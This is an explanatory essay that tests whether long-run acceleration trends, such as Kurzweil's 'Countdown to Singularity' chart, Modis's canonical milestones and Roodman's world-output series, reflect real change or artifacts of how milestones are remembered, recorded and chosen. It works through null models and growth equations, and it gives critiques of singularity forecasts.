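# Are long-run acceleration trends real, or artifacts of how milestones are chosen?

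## What an acceleration trend is, and how a record can create one

An acceleration trend is a long-run pattern in which change gets faster towards the present. People who find such trends in history draw on two kinds of evidence. One is a list of dated key events. For example, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists 28 "canonical" milestones, starting with the Big Bang. They include the origin of life 4 billion years ago, the first eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) 2.1 billion years ago and the first multicellular life 1 billion years ago. From the origin of life onwards, the first five gaps between milestones are about 1.9 billion, 1.1 billion, 570 million, 220 million and 80 million years. This shortening of the gaps towards the present is called interval compression.

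The other kind of evidence is a series of estimates of the world's population or output at successive dates. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compiled one for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

Various writers have extended both patterns forward, either to a "singularity", a date at which change becomes infinitely fast or at least too fast to follow, or to an explosion of economic growth driven by AI. These forecasts raise two questions. Did change really accelerate, or does the pattern come from how people remember, record and choose events? And if the acceleration was real, can we infer anything about the future from it? Even a real acceleration may not continue. World population growth sped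 up over many centuries, but it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020, as Roodman notes, it had fallen by half.

### Growth rates that depend on size

A single equation covers the types of growth that matter here:

growth rate = s × size^B

The growth rate is a percentage, size is population or output, and s is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power B, called the scale exponent. The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this form to world population in 1960. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits them as the first to notice how well it matches very long series.

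If B is 0, the growth rate stays at s whatever the size. This is exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate, and its doubling time never changes. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size and doubling times shrink, so growth is superexponential. If B is 1, a world population twice as large grows at twice the rate. The economist Michael Kremer made this case central to the study of population in 1993. The table follows two quantities that both start at size 1 and initially grow by 1% a year.

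| Size | B = 0: years for this doubling | B = 0: total years so far | B = 1: years for this doubling | B = 1: total years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69 | 69 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 to 4 | 69 | 139 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 to 8 | 69 | 208 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 69 | 277 | 6.3 | 93.8 |
| 16 to 32 | 69 | 347 | 3.1 | 96.9 |

The last column never exceeds 100. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on approaches 100, and infinitely many doublings fit into a century. In general, each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before. At B = 0.5 that is about 71%, so the doublings take 59, 41, 29 years and so on, for a total of 200. For any B above 0, the fraction is less than one, so the total is finite and the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. At B = 0, every doubling takes equally long, so the total grows without limit.

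The algebra implies that the time left until output becomes infinite equals 1 divided by (B × the current growth rate). *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a result of this kind using the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of past world output. It finds that the growth rate rises with size in a way that corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, and that an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinite output. The formula gives 200 years for a B of 0.5 and 133 years for a B of 0.75.

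Growth is hyperbolic if its curve, taken literally, reaches infinity at a finite date. (In a narrow sense, the word covers only B = 1.) Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Roodman points to a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can get ever faster without reaching a singularity, because the logarithm of size, not size itself, grows exponentially. The equation above reaches infinity at a finite date whenever B is positive, so anyone who fits it with a positive B gets an end date before looking at what the data do near the end.

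Fitted end dates have a poor record. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a hyperbola with B = 1 fitted to world output from 1 to 1973 CE. The curve accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the estimates but becomes infinite in 1987. Von Foerster's group, apparently as a joke, put the end date for world population at Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth left that curve when it began to slow after 1968. Few people who fit such curves expect the quantity to become infinite. Roodman observes that inventions take time to spread and that these delays rule out an infinite economy, but not an enormous one.

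### What a straight line on a chart means

On ordinary axes, Roodman's GWP series looks flat for millennia and then almost vertical. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as long as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. With size on a logarithmic axis and time on an ordinary one, exponential growth makes a straight line, because size multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Superexponential growth makes a curve that bends upwards. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) uses this as its test. It plots the logarithm of world population from year 0 to 1970 against ordinary time and finds a strong upward bend. It also finds faster-than-exponential growth in world output up to 2000.

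A chart with two logarithmic axes works differently. Its horizontal axis counts the years remaining before some chosen date, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before it at equal distances. The growth equation, solved for size, reads

size = (s × B × years remaining)^(−1/B)

and the logarithm of both sides turns it into a straight line with slope −1/B. At B = 1, each tenfold fall in the years remaining brings a tenfold rise in size, and at B = 0.5 a hundredfold rise. So a straight line on one logarithmic axis means steady growth, while a straight line on these two means growth that heads for infinity on the chosen date. Exponential growth comes out curved on the second chart.

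For the chart in his plain-language account, Roodman chose to count time back from 2047, the median explosion year in his own stochastic model of world output (one with random shocks). The time axis gives the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 as much room as the 9,000 years that end in 1047. Plotted this way, the data for gross world product (GWP) lie close to a line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. Some of that smoothness comes from the vertical axis, which covers almost five powers of ten, so a period in which output stood at twice its trend makes only a small bump.

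Milestone charts, such as the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, plot how long ago each event happened against the gap before the next one, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line with slope 1 means that the gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age. For example, if an event 10,000 years ago was followed by another 5,000 years later, an event 100 years ago was followed by another 50 years later. Events that follow this rule are evenly spread in log time, with the same number in each tenfold range of years before the present. The gaps therefore shrink to zero at the present, whichever year is taken as the present.

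### How remembering, recording and choosing distort a list

Recency bias is the tendency to judge recent events more important than equally important older ones. It shows up when people are asked to name the great events of world history. In an earlier survey of six Asian and six Western samples, which Liu et al. (2009) set out to update, more than two thirds of the events and people named belonged to the past 100 years. The most common answers were the Second World War and Hitler. In twelve further countries, the shares were 72% of events and 78% of people. The last century makes up about 2% of the time since the invention of writing, though it may deserve some of this attention.

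The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up an accelerating list and then explained why readers should distrust it. Schmidhuber (2006), *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, places the main chapters of human history 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 lifetime before 2040, counting a lifetime as 80 years. He discloses that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the 2040 end point. He then imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on Western book printing (around 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that individual memory and history books both give equal space to successive stretches of the past, each twice as long as the next more recent one. A record kept this way is evenly spread in log time no matter what happened.

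Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the objection has some truth but argues that it does not apply to his list. If a compiler takes only a handful of the most important events, he says, their importance should survive the passage of time, and people recognised most of the recent milestones at once. This addresses old milestones that everyone has forgotten and new ones that nobody has noticed. But a compiler could still mistake an ordinary event for a milestone because it is recent, which is the error that would crowd the recent end of the list.

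Unequal documentation means that older events leave fewer and less precisely dated traces. For example, the number of earthquakes in the catalogue keeps rising because more instruments now detect more of them, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* An older page, *Are Earthquakes Really on the Increase?*, reports that the number of seismograph stations grew from about 350 in 1931 to more than 8,000 by the time of writing, while the number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more stayed fairly constant.

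Archaeologists have the same trouble with remains that decay. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* handles it with a null model, which shows what pattern the record would produce if nothing had really changed. The model assumes a population of constant size whose remains disappear with age, at a rate that other researchers had worked out from traces of volcanic activity. Such a population leaves exponentially fewer datable finds from earlier periods, so it looks like a growing population on a chart of dated finds.

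Compiler selection is the effect of the list-maker's choices about which events to include, group or leave out. Where people live affects what they count as world history. In *We Made History*, Zaromb and colleagues (2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what share of world history their own country had contributed. The average answers ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia, and added up to 1,156% across all the countries.

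How events are grouped matters as much as which events are included. Modis notes that his milestone dates are generally averages over clusters of events. His entry for 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion, the move of plants onto land, and the first trees, reptiles, insects and amphibians. Splitting that entry would shrink the gaps in the old part of the list, and merging several twentieth-century entries would widen the gaps in the recent part.

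### What a list can and cannot show

All three effects fit into one accounting identity:

observed rate of events = true rate × chance of being recorded × chance of being chosen

The last term is the chance that a compiler picks an event, given that a record of it exists. Unequal documentation makes old events less likely to be recorded, while recency bias and compiler selection affect which recorded events are chosen. To illustrate how strong the combined effect can be, suppose that 100 notable things happen in every century, with no acceleration.

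| Years ago | True rate per century | Chance recorded | Chance chosen | Observed rate per century | Typical gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10 | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 2% | 0.1 | 1,000 years |

The gaps in the finished list shrink tenfold at each step, so the list makes a perfect straight line on a milestone chart. The list would be the same if the true rate had risen a hundredfold while both chances stayed fixed. One can recover only the product of the three terms from a list alone.

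The identity also shows how much bias a sceptic has to assume. If the observed rate rises a millionfold while the true rate stays constant, the two chances combined must also rise a millionfold. A compiler who wants a few entries for each chapter of the story, and whose early chapters cover a billion years, will produce a rise that large without intending to.

Separating the terms takes outside evidence about at least one of them. Seismologists have such evidence because they can count their stations and large earthquakes are hard to miss. Archaeologists who track ancient populations with radiocarbon dates use a scheme from John Rick, who distinguished biases in how people create remains, how well the remains survive and how researchers investigate them. Such checks can also confirm that a trend is real. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American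 Southwest* compares a decline inferred from radiocarbon with tree-ring dates, and the two records agree.

### Why output series are different, and where they are weak

A series of world output estimates the level of output at each date, so its compiler doesn't have to judge which events were important. The growth rate follows from two levels and the time between them. Leaving out a date only joins two intervals into one, so the identity above barely applies. But the early levels are partly assumptions. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. From then until 1500, wherever he lacks an estimate from the economist Angus Maddison, he assumes that income per person rose in step with population. Published population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers copied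 and adjusted one another's numbers. The margins of error he takes from a climate-modelling database are ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Errors of that size cannot remove the acceleration. Output grew by an average of about 0.09% a year between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and if the true starting figure was twice as high, the average falls only to about 0.08%. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. If it had always grown that fast, the whole world economy of the early 1300s would have been smaller than one person's subsistence income. But the guesses can affect whether growth appears to have risen smoothly with the size of the economy or stayed low and then jumped. For example, under Roodman's rule for filling in incomes, income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell after the Black Death, whereas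 historians think that incomes in Europe rose.

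## Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Unlike an output series, a milestone list depends on its compiler's judgement. The best-known example is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). It puts the main steps of biological evolution and of technology on one graph, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Kurzweil takes it as evidence that change has kept accelerating for almost 4 billion years. He explains the acceleration by saying that each stage of evolution creates a capability that the next stage uses, so the next stage arrives sooner. For example, evolution guided by DNA produced brains, which then produced technology.

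### The events and the axes

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows an event's age, and the vertical axis shows the gap between that event and the next. The personal computer, for instance, is at 27 years before the present with a gap of 14 years, because the World Wide Web followed it 14 years later. inspired12's *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*, a GitHub page, reproduces the numbers behind the chart. The last column of the table below shows each gap divided by the event's age.

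| Event | Years before present | Years to next event | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 65% |
| Cells with nuclei, multicellular organisms | 1.3 billion | 750 million | 58% |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million | 220 million | 40% |
| Reptiles | 330 million | 135 million | 41% |
| Mammals | 195 million | 113.5 million | 58% |
| Primates | 81.5 million | 49 million | 60% |
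| Apes (Hominoidea) | 32.5 million | 25.5 million | 78% |
| Hominidae | 7 million | 3.1 million | 44% |
| Walking upright | 3.9 million | 2.1 million | 54% |
| Genus Homo, specialised stone tools | 1.8 million | 800,000 | 44% |
| Spoken language | 1 million | 700,000 | 70% |
| Homo sapiens | 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| Homo sapiens sapiens | 100,000 | 75,000 | 75% |
| Art, early cities | 25,000 | 15,000 | 60% |
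| Agriculture | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Writing, wheel | 5,000 | 2,490 | 50% |
| City states | 2,510 | 1,960 | 78% |
| Printing, experimental method | 550 | 325 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 95 | 42% |
| Telephone, electricity, radio | 130 | 65 | 50% |
| Computer | 65 | 38 | 58% |
| Personal computer | 27 | 14 | 52% |

The gap between one event and the next shrinks from 2.4 billion years to 14 years, but each gap is between 40% and 78% of the earlier event's age. Each tenfold span of time, from 10–100 years ago to 1–10 billion years ago, contains two to four events. The events are therefore spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic time scale.

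*Countdown to Singularity*, the source list on the book's website, cites papers in *Science* and *Nature* for many of the biological events and reference works for much of the technology. These sources support the dates, but they do not explain why each event belongs on the list. For example, spoken language has its own entry, while the telephone, electricity and radio share one.

### Fifteen lists from the same vantage point

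Critics accused Kurzweil of choosing only points that fit the line. He responded in a 2005 talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, by pointing to lists that other people had compiled. In a 2006 journal article he added that most of these compilers did not discuss acceleration. The book combines fifteen such lists in a second plot, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The compilers disagree about dates and choose different events, so the points form a thicker band than on Kurzweil's chart, but the band follows the same line. Kurzweil concludes that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events".

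The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the lists, objected to this use of them. Modis (2006) explains in *The Singularity Myth* that two of his fourteen sets of milestones were not independent. One came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis added himself, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. The remaining twelve lists heavily influenced both. Kurzweil's fifteenth list is the average of thirteen of the others. Another list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with dates of its own.

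In the fifteen-list plot, every point less than 200 years before the present comes from Modis's own list or from the average, and these two give identical dates for the last four milestones. The part of the line closest to the supposed singularity therefore depends on one person's judgement.

Some of the lists do not accelerate over long stretches. Sagan's calendar compresses 15 billion years into a single year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Between 570 million and 41 million years ago, the gaps in his list are all between 38 and 50 million years, or roughly one calendar day. In the last 4,800 years, they are all between 400 and 500 years, or roughly one calendar second. Sagan's events crowd together towards the present because he switched from days to seconds, which is necessary to show human history on such a calendar.

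Lists that cover a shorter period show the same lack of acceleration. Johanson and Edgar's list of early human relatives has thirteen gaps between 4.4 million and 100,000 years ago. The first seven average 300,000 years and the last six about 370,000. The list from a symposium on the history of life has five consecutive gaps of 100 million years each. On the combined plot, lists like these add points to a band that slopes steadily down, although the gaps within each list stay about the same. The acceleration comes mostly from combining lists with different time scales.

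Even fifteen lists with no overlap would not be fifteen independent tests of whether history accelerated, because the compilers all worked within a few decades of one another and drew on the same fossils and much the same historical writing. Combining their lists evens out errors that differ from one compiler to the next, such as disagreements over when agriculture began, but it cannot remove a bias they share. If every compiler gives more space to recent events than to distant ones, all fifteen lists will produce the same line. Lists from much earlier centuries would make a better test, because a bias toward recent events would favor a different period.

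### The null model: events evenly spread in log time

The same straight line appears if a compiler simply spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline. Each event's age is then the previous one's divided by a fixed number r:

age of next event = age ÷ r

The gap between the two events is the difference between their ages:

gap = age − age ÷ r = age × (1 − 1/r)

The gap is therefore a fixed fraction of the age. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

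log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/r)

The last term is a constant, so on Kurzweil's axes the points lie on a straight line with slope 1. The choice of r affects only how far the line sits below the diagonal, where the gap equals the age.

Suppose a compiler wants 28 dates, from 10 billion to 10 years ago, with a constant ratio r between successive ages. The first age is a billion times the last, and there are 27 steps between them, so r is the 27th root of a billion, or about 2.15. Each gap is then 1 − 1/2.15, or about 54%, of the age of the earlier date.

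| Entry | Years before present | Years to next entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 5.4 billion |
| 2 | 4.6 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 4 | 1 billion | 540 million |
| 22 | 1,000 | 540 |
| 25 | 100 | 54 |
| 27 | 22 | 12 |
| 28 | 10 | |

The table makes a perfect "countdown", even though its only inputs are the first date, the last date and the number of entries. The 22 gaps between Kurzweil's milestones average 57% of the earlier milestone's age.

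A compiler need not space the entries on purpose. Suppose notable events happen at a constant rate of k per year, and the chance that an event of age t gets onto the list is c/t. The number of entries to expect between ages a and b is then

k × c × ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This depends only on the ratio of b to a, so every tenfold stretch gets the same number of entries, about 2.3 × k × c. For three entries per stretch, as in the table, k × c must be about 1.3. One way to get there is to have 13 notable events per century, with a compiler who lists everything from ten years ago, a tenth of what happened a hundred years ago and a billionth of what happened 10 billion years ago. Over 10 billion years, 1.3 billion events happen and about 27 make the list, which gives a straight line apart from random scatter.

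Pierre de Vries made the spacing argument in a January 2006 post on his blog deepfreeze9, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*. He assumes that list makers want to cover a very long period but also include recent events, so that the list means something to present readers. A logarithmic timeline lets them do both. He suggests that someone in 1600 would name as many earth-shaking events for the previous century as a modern writer would for the twentieth, while the modern writer reduces those older events to "the Reformation".

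De Vries also tested the idea on Modis's milestone data. He plotted the gap against the age on ordinary axes and fitted a straight line, which accounted for about 70% of the variation in the gaps (R² ≈ 0.7). This adds little to the case for the null model, which rests on the algebra. On ordinary axes, everything from the last 100 million years lies within 1% of the origin, so a handful of very old events determine the fit. It shows only that the data are consistent with the model. Modis similarly objected that Kurzweil printed R² values beside his exponential curves as a mark of quality, although a high value does not show that a curve is the right one.

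De Vries suspected that population growth was still the main cause of the faster pace of the last two thousand years, with bias playing a smaller part. He had argued in an earlier post that population growth could explain this pace because more people make more breakthroughs. He did not test how much population and bias each contributed.

### How much a straight line on these axes can show

It is easy to get a straight line on these axes. The next event always happens before the present, so the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. Any gap between 10% and 100% of the age falls within a band one power of ten deep, on a chart whose axes cover about nine powers of ten. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post on Kurzweil's book, notes that doubling or halving a value barely moves its point.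 The shift is about 3% of the axis length.

The line does show that Kurzweil's events are not spaced evenly in ordinary time. If they were, every gap would be about 170 million years and the points would form a horizontal line.

Kurzweil's points are also closer to the line than random choice would put them. If events fell at random in log time, at the average density of his chart, about 44% of the gaps would be shorter than 40% of the earlier event's age. None of his 22 gaps is that short, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The spacing could come from a law of evolution of the kind Kurzweil describes, or from a compiler who merges events that come close together and drops the lesser ones.

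The entry for the telephone, electricity and radio suggests the second explanation. A Technology Liberation Front post questions counting these as one event, since each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Splitting them into three events 15 years apart, as the post proposes, would replace the entry at 130 years ago with entries at 130, 115 and 100. The gaps after the first two would be 12% and 13% of each event's age, far below any other on the chart, and the gap after the third would be 35%. The post adds that, counted this way, major inventions have arrived fairly steadily since the Industrial Revolution, one every 15 to 20 years.

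### Extending the line to the present

The last point on Kurzweil's chart is 27 years before the present. In September 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he concluded that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. He asked why the singularity, which Kurzweil had put in 2045, was not already imminent.

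The null model explains what Drum found, because the gaps between its events shrink to zero at the present. At the average spacing of Kurzweil's chart, each event is about 2.4 times closer to the present than the one before. After an event ten years ago, others would follow about four years ago, 21 months ago, eight months ago and so on, with nine by yesterday and infinitely many more in the final day.

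In an email that Drum published, Kurzweil replied that a log-log plot should not be extended. He argued that a trend can be extended only if it forms a straight line on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and only after checking that it will not run into limits. He added that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future, and that his chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

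He is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only over the years from the personal computer to 2005, which had already passed and lie within the range of the axis. If the pattern described real events, it should have continued through those years, and it did not. One could reply that people need time to recognise a milestone, but then an event's chance of making the list depends on its age, as the null model assumes.

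In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that if the exponential pattern of change continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His own list has three entries for that century: modern physics; the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy; and the internet with the human genome. AI advanced quickly in 2025, but the year did not bring more than three events of that size.

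In 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized Drum's finding in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book *The Technium*. He argued that any such chart seems to show a singularity at the moment when someone draws it. For example, Benjamin Franklin would have found the singularity arriving in 1800 if he had drawn the chart then, though he actually died in 1790. Kelly thought that linear axes would not help either, since an exponential curve looks almost vertical wherever the chart ends. He called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential acceleration.

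His argument holds for exponential growth, where no date on the curve is special, but not for a quantity that follows a hyperbola, because an observer who counted back from the wrong end date would see the points bend away from a straight line. A list drawn up in 1800 and plotted by years before 1800 should therefore make a straight line if compilers' habits produce the pattern, but not if events really were converging on the early twenty-first century.

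In 2006, a sceptic writing for Technology Liberation Front made up a list of milestones that someone might have compiled in 1906: the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The gap between each milestone and the next is 56%, 50%, 30%, 57% and 60% of the earlier one's age, much like the gaps in Kurzweil's list, and the post jokes that humans should have transcended biology around 1945. But this list was invented to prove a point, and only lists that people really drew up in earlier centuries could settle the matter.

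### What Kurzweil's replies concede

Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly that May in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" for the reasons Kelly gave, and agrees that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and does not mean a point of infinite growth. He cares about the level a technology reaches. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which made the same shape on a logarithmic chart but changed the world.

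This is a reasonable answer to Kelly, but it means the chart cannot be extended to forecast the singularity. The date of 2045 has to come from elsewhere, and Modis notes that it depends heavily on Kurzweil's projections of computing power. Those projections may be right, but the milestones do not support them.

Kurzweil still uses the chart to support one claim, that paradigm shifts came faster and faster in the past. The null model undermines that claim, because someone who chose milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline would draw the same line whether or not the shifts sped up. If Kurzweil accepts Kelly's reasons, he also accepts that the line heads for the present because the axis counts back from the present. In that case, the chart is not independent evidence that the present is special.

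The milestones also fail Kurzweil's own test for a trend that can be extended. On a chart with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic axis for the gaps, they form a curve, because the gaps' halving time keeps changing. From the Industrial Revolution to the telephone, the gap fell from 95 years to 65, a rate that would halve it in about 170 years. The halving time is about 84 years from the telephone to the computer, and about 26 years from the computer to the personal computer. In the book, Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts is now doubling every ten years, which is much faster than even the 26-year figure.

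For a valid extension, Kurzweil refers Kelly to a different chart in the book, which shows how long communication technologies such as the telephone, television and the mobile phone took to reach mass use. Adoption times are better evidence because researchers can measure them without deciding which events in history count as milestones. But they cover only a few modern technologies, so they cannot show that change has been accelerating since the origin of life.

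## Modis's canonical milestones

Modis had collected most of the lists in Kurzweil's fifteen-list plot a few years earlier for his own forecast. Kurzweil took the data as a sign that a singularity is coming, while Modis concluded that change was already near its fastest and would soon slow down.

### From thirteen lists to 28 dates

Modis began with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues brainstormed. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists other people had made. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen lists, including Sagan's cosmic calendar with 47 entries, one from the American Museum of Natural History with 20, and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with 16. Modis added a list of his own, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century.

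Only Modis and Paul Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. Most of the other compilers wanted to show how events were spread over time. Modis argues that, in choosing what to list, they also judged which events were most significant. But a timeline for students or museum visitors also has to cover every era, eventful or not.

The thirteen lists contain 302 dates and often disagree, putting the Big Bang, for example, anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis merged them with a histogram, which divides time into bins and counts the dates in each. His bins grow geometrically into the past, so an old bin may cover a billion years and a recent one a few decades. He tried several bin sizes, then set the bins so that each would hold one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became a "canonical" milestone. Counting the most recent, there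 are 28, from the Big Bang to the internet and the human genome, which share the date 1995.

### What geometric bins do to the dates

Suppose one notable event happens every 100 years, and a perfect record lists all 127 events from 12,700 to 100 years ago, so there is no acceleration and no bias. We then sort the events into bins, each covering twice as much time as the one after it, and use the average date in each bin as a milestone.

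| Bin (years ago) | Events in bin | Milestone date (years ago) | Gap to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 64 | 9,550 | 4,800 |
| 3,200 to 6,400 | 32 | 4,750 | 2,400 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 16 | 2,350 | 1,200 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 8 | 1,150 | 600 |
| 400 to 800 | 4 | 550 | 300 |
| 200 to 400 | 2 | 250 | 150 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 | 100 | |

The events are always 100 years apart, but the gaps between milestones halve at every step towards the present because each bin yields one milestone, whether it holds 64 events or one. A different set of events would move the averages within their bins but not out of them. As long as no bin is empty, the milestones are roughly evenly spaced in log time.

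Modis's bins were less rigid than these because he fitted them to the clusters he saw, but the clusters still turned out roughly evenly spaced in log time. Up to the milestone 50 years before 2000, each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, and the average ratio is 2.12. The null model for Kurzweil's chart, with 28 dates evenly spread in log time, had a ratio of 2.15.

The clusters are partly real, because thirteen lists that repeat the same famous events will produce dates clustered around each one. They show that the compilers agree about which events are famous. But the distance between clusters still depends on how many events the compilers listed per era and how finely Modis divided the combined dates.

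### A measure of complexity made from gaps

Modis wanted to know how fast the complexity of the world has grown, and no agreed way to measure complexity exists. He therefore started from the importance of a milestone, which he defined as

importance = added complexity × time to the next milestone

A milestone matters more if it changes more, or if its effects last longer before something else changes the world again. He then assumed that all canonical milestones are equally important. Importance becomes a constant, and

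added complexity = constant / time to the next milestone

In his units the constant is about 1, so a milestone adds complexity equal to 1 divided by the number of years until the next milestone. Modern physics, which came 50 years before the cluster with the transistor and DNA, scores 0.02. The calculation uses only dates, so any other event with the same date would get the same score.

A milestone's score also depends on when the next one occurs. In 2002, Modis expected the next milestone to come 38 years after the internet (1995), which gave the internet a score of 0.0265. He now counts AI as that milestone and dates it to 2023, which shortens the gap to 28 years and raises the internet's score by about a third. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this effect.

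The measure is valid only if the milestones are equally important. Modis defended this assumption in 2002 with the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of all milestones account for four fifths of the complexity. He argued that if one keeps only the most important milestones, they should differ little from one another. The rule suggests the opposite, because the largest items in the distribution behind it differ the most. The same split recurs within the top fifth, so a fifth of those milestones account for four fifths of the complexity that group adds.

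Modis (2026) restated the defence in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, arguing that each milestone was transformative enough to reshape later human development, which makes them "broadly comparable in civilizational weight". But events that pass the same threshold can still differ in weight, and the threshold may be lower for recent events. He calls the approach a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

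### Explosion or slowdown

Modis plotted the added complexity against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 27, and not against its date, because on an ordinary time axis all of human history would shrink to a point. He fitted two curves to the result. The first was an exponential. The second was bell-shaped:

added complexity = M × α / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the number of the milestone, x₀ is the value of x at the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total complexity that will ever accumulate. The bell curve is the growth rate of a logistic function, the S-shaped curve that describes, for example, a rabbit population growing in a fenced field. Well before the peak, the bell curve is almost identical to an exponential.

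The exponential Modis fitted in 2002 rises by a factor of 2.13 per milestone, almost exactly the average ratio between the ages of successive milestones. If dates are evenly spaced in log time, the gaps between them shrink by the same factor as their ages, so the two numbers must agree. The steepness of the curve is therefore another measure of how far apart the clusters are in log time.

The two curves lead to opposite forecasts. On the exponential, the next gaps between milestones shrink from 13.4 years to 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. They add up to only about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would happen in that time. On the bell curve, which Modis chose, the next gaps lengthen from 38 years to 45 and then 69.

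Modis preferred the bell curve to the exponential for two reasons. It fitted better, at a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and the exponential led to absurd results, such as milestones five days apart within 25 years. But a 30% level is not low enough to reject a curve. The level also depends on the error bars, and where a cluster had only one entry, as in the last hundred years, Modis assigned the average error. The absurd results show that the exponential must eventually fail, but it could do so after one more milestone or after six. By 2012 Modis described the quality of the fit as a weak argument.

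*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* notes that both curves describe the data about equally well except at the last point, the 45 years between the transistor cluster in 1950 and the internet in 1995. The exponential predicted 29 years. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer between these two milestones. If Modis had included it at 1977, the gaps would have been 27 and 18 years, against 29 and 13 on his exponential. So whether his list pointed to an explosion or a slowdown depended on whether the personal computer counted as a separate milestone.

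Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect complexity to follow a bell-shaped curve. When cream is poured into coffee, the cup is easy to describe before the two mix and after the mixture is uniform. It is hardest to describe in between, when it is full of swirls. Entropy, or disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so if entropy rises along an S-shaped curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped one. But the coffee cup is a closed system, and he describes the world of his milestones as an open one. Even if the analogy holds, it does not show when complexity peaks.

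The bell curve is symmetrical, so the gaps between milestones must lengthen after the peak just as they shortened before it. Modis concluded from this in 2002 that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

The fits are loose enough to allow very different forecasts. In 2006 Modis made a second estimate from Kurzweil's claim that we are at the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive. This estimate implied a new milestone every six months by about 2020, while Modis's own fit implied none until 2033. He called the two estimates "in good agreement considering the crudeness of the methods".

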